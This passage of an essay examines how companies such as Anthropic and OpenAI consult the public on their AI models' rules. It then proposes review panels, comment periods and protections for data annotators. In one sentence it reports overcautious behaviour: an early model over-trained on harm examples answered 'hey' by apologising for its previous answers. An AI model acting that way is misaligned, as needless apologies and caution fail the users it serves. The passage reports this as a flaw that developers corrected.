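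Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Developers rarely run such controlled comparisons, although this one used an AI rater and the models are now old. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, most noticeably on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

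More surprisingly, both models gave similar answers to opinion questions, and both were closer to liberals than to conservatives, even though the public had asked for balanced information that reflected all sides. This may be because the developers trained both models on the same prompts, assembled before the public wrote its rules. They later called this a likely mistake, because some of the new principles may have had few relevant prompts. If few prompts were about politics, a rule about political balance couldn't have changed much.

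The organisers also made many decisions without a public vote. They invited only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because participants in earlier pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. They removed statements they considered, for example, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form the training method required. Merging kept the constitution short, but an idea proposed by many people could then count for no more than one proposed by a single person.

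The amount of training data on each subject also mattered. The first models had learned from so many examples about harm that one responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous answers. The developers fixed this by giving those examples less weight, which probably affected users more than most of the principles did. Anthropic published these choices in unusual detail, and its account is the best evidence that a public vote on the principles leaves much of the power with the people who run the training.

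*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Instead of judging the rules, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

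The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec because the model doing the ranking might have agreed with people nearly as often without it. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the text. In Findeis and colleagues' tests on ordinary preferences, AI models matched people's choices about as well without written principles as with them. Running the ranking again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from it.

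Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It rejected more closely tailored political content, despite substantial support, because such content could be used to target individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

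The refusals were defensible because the study had asked about people's preferences on individual prompts, not about wider effects on society. A political message that looks harmless to one reader may be dangerous if a campaign sends a different version to every voter. But the example shows that a consultation does little to bind a company. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules, which users can't override.

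Neither company appears to have published a consultation on this scale in 2026. Anthropic thanks outside reviewers in its January constitution but does not describe them as having any power to change the text. Lawfare leaves open whether people who examine the document will ever have meaningful authority to amend it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, goes further. It finds that Anthropic gives itself the role of deciding, and argues that such a thorough document can make questions the public should still be debating look settled.

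That is a real danger, though a secret document would be even harder to debate. A company that wanted to give the public more authority could, for example, promise before the vote to adopt any change that won two thirds of the votes in each opinion group, unless a named executive published a reason for refusing. Participants would need to see the final wording and the arguments against it, and the company would need to include enough relevant prompts in training. In the United States, a law forcing a company to adopt the public's political rules would probably conflict with the First Amendment, so this kind of promise would have to be voluntary or part of a contract.

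### Who could review a change?

A consultation every few years is too infrequent for guidelines that change every few days. Notice and comment, the procedure American agencies use to make most regulations, would let people respond to individual changes. An agency publishes a draft, accepts comments for a fixed period and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A developer could do the same for changes to its rules on politics or its own interests, accepting comments for perhaps 30 days and then explaining why it had accepted or rejected the main objections.

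OpenAI already collects public comments and says that many changes to the Model Spec have come from them, but it has no duty to wait for comments or answer them. Any required waiting period would need an exception for urgent fixes, such as a rule to stop a chatbot encouraging self-harm, so that the company could act first and take comments afterwards. Organised groups would send far more comments than ordinary users, but this matters less if the company responds to the arguments instead of counting the comments.

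A standing panel could read material that the public can't, including drafts, test results and complaints. Its members might include a survey researcher, a former annotator and people with different political views. They would serve fixed terms so that the company couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome report. Meta created a similar body, the Oversight Board, in 2020 to review its decisions about social media posts. Meta agreed to be bound by the board's rulings on individual posts, but not by its policy recommendations.

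The panel may do better to publish its objections to guidelines than to impose its own wording. A panel that rewrote the definition of a word like "harmful" would be making policy. Publishing an objection leaves the company responsible for the rule and makes a dubious rule harder to keep. A company could set up such a panel on its own, or a group of large customers could insist on one.

A right to challenge a guideline would be stronger, and it would work best on narrow grounds. A user or annotator might show that a guideline contradicts the company's published specification, or that the company told annotators which answer to prefer while claiming to collect independent opinions. The reviewer could decide either complaint by comparing documents. The rules would have to let people complain without proving individual harm, to avoid the problem in Arizona, where voters struggled to show that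 a slanted title had harmed them personally.

Disputed guidelines are harder to remedy than a disputed ballot title, because correcting the text doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The company would have to find the labels made under the disputed version, remove or replace them, and test whether the next model behaves differently. It can do this only if it recorded which version applied to each label. A company could grant a right to challenge its guidelines in its own rules or contracts. Consumer protection agencies may also be able to act if a false public promise misleads customers.

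### Protecting annotators who object

Annotators see the instructions every day, so they are often the first to notice that a rule is confusing, or that the client's answers in a chat room contradict the official text. Reviewers can examine only the problems they hear about, and Díaz and colleagues cite research suggesting that annotators have good reason to keep quiet. In one survey, 94% of workers on online platforms had had work rejected or gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions, and clients could block workers who sent them feedback.

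Conditions in the United States seem little better. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the nonprofit TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they hadn't had adequate training. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour.

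A union has an interest in findings like these, and 160 people may not be typical of the workforce. Still, the complaints about training and time matter for the quality of labels as well as for working conditions. An annotator who has to rush will probably pay less attention to a long guideline, and a company that never hears about the time pressure may blame the annotator for the resulting errors.

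AWU-CWA and TechEquity call on companies to let workers organise, bargain and take collective action without fear of breaking strict non-disclosure agreements. A useful channel for questions about guidelines would let annotators question a rule without losing pay, require an answer within a few days, and record both question and answer where everyone on the project can read them. It would also let annotators skip a task when the rule makes no sense to them, so that the company doesn't mistake a guess for a preference.

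Annotators also need a way to report problems with the guidelines to someone outside the company. Non-disclosure agreements could allow reports to the review panel or a regulator, which would protect trade secrets better than leaks to journalists do. Some annotators would probably use this channel to promote their own politics, which may worry companies. But the panel could check each complaint against the guidelines and the labels, and would have more reason to investigate if annotators with different political views objected to the same sentence.

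Developers could put these protections into their contracts with the firms that supply annotators. Unions could bargain for them where workers have organised, and legislatures could extend whistleblower laws beyond catastrophic risks to cover false statements about how a company trains its models. Such a law would be easier to defend in court than a rule about political content, because it would protect people who report deception but would not dictate the content of a company's guidelines.
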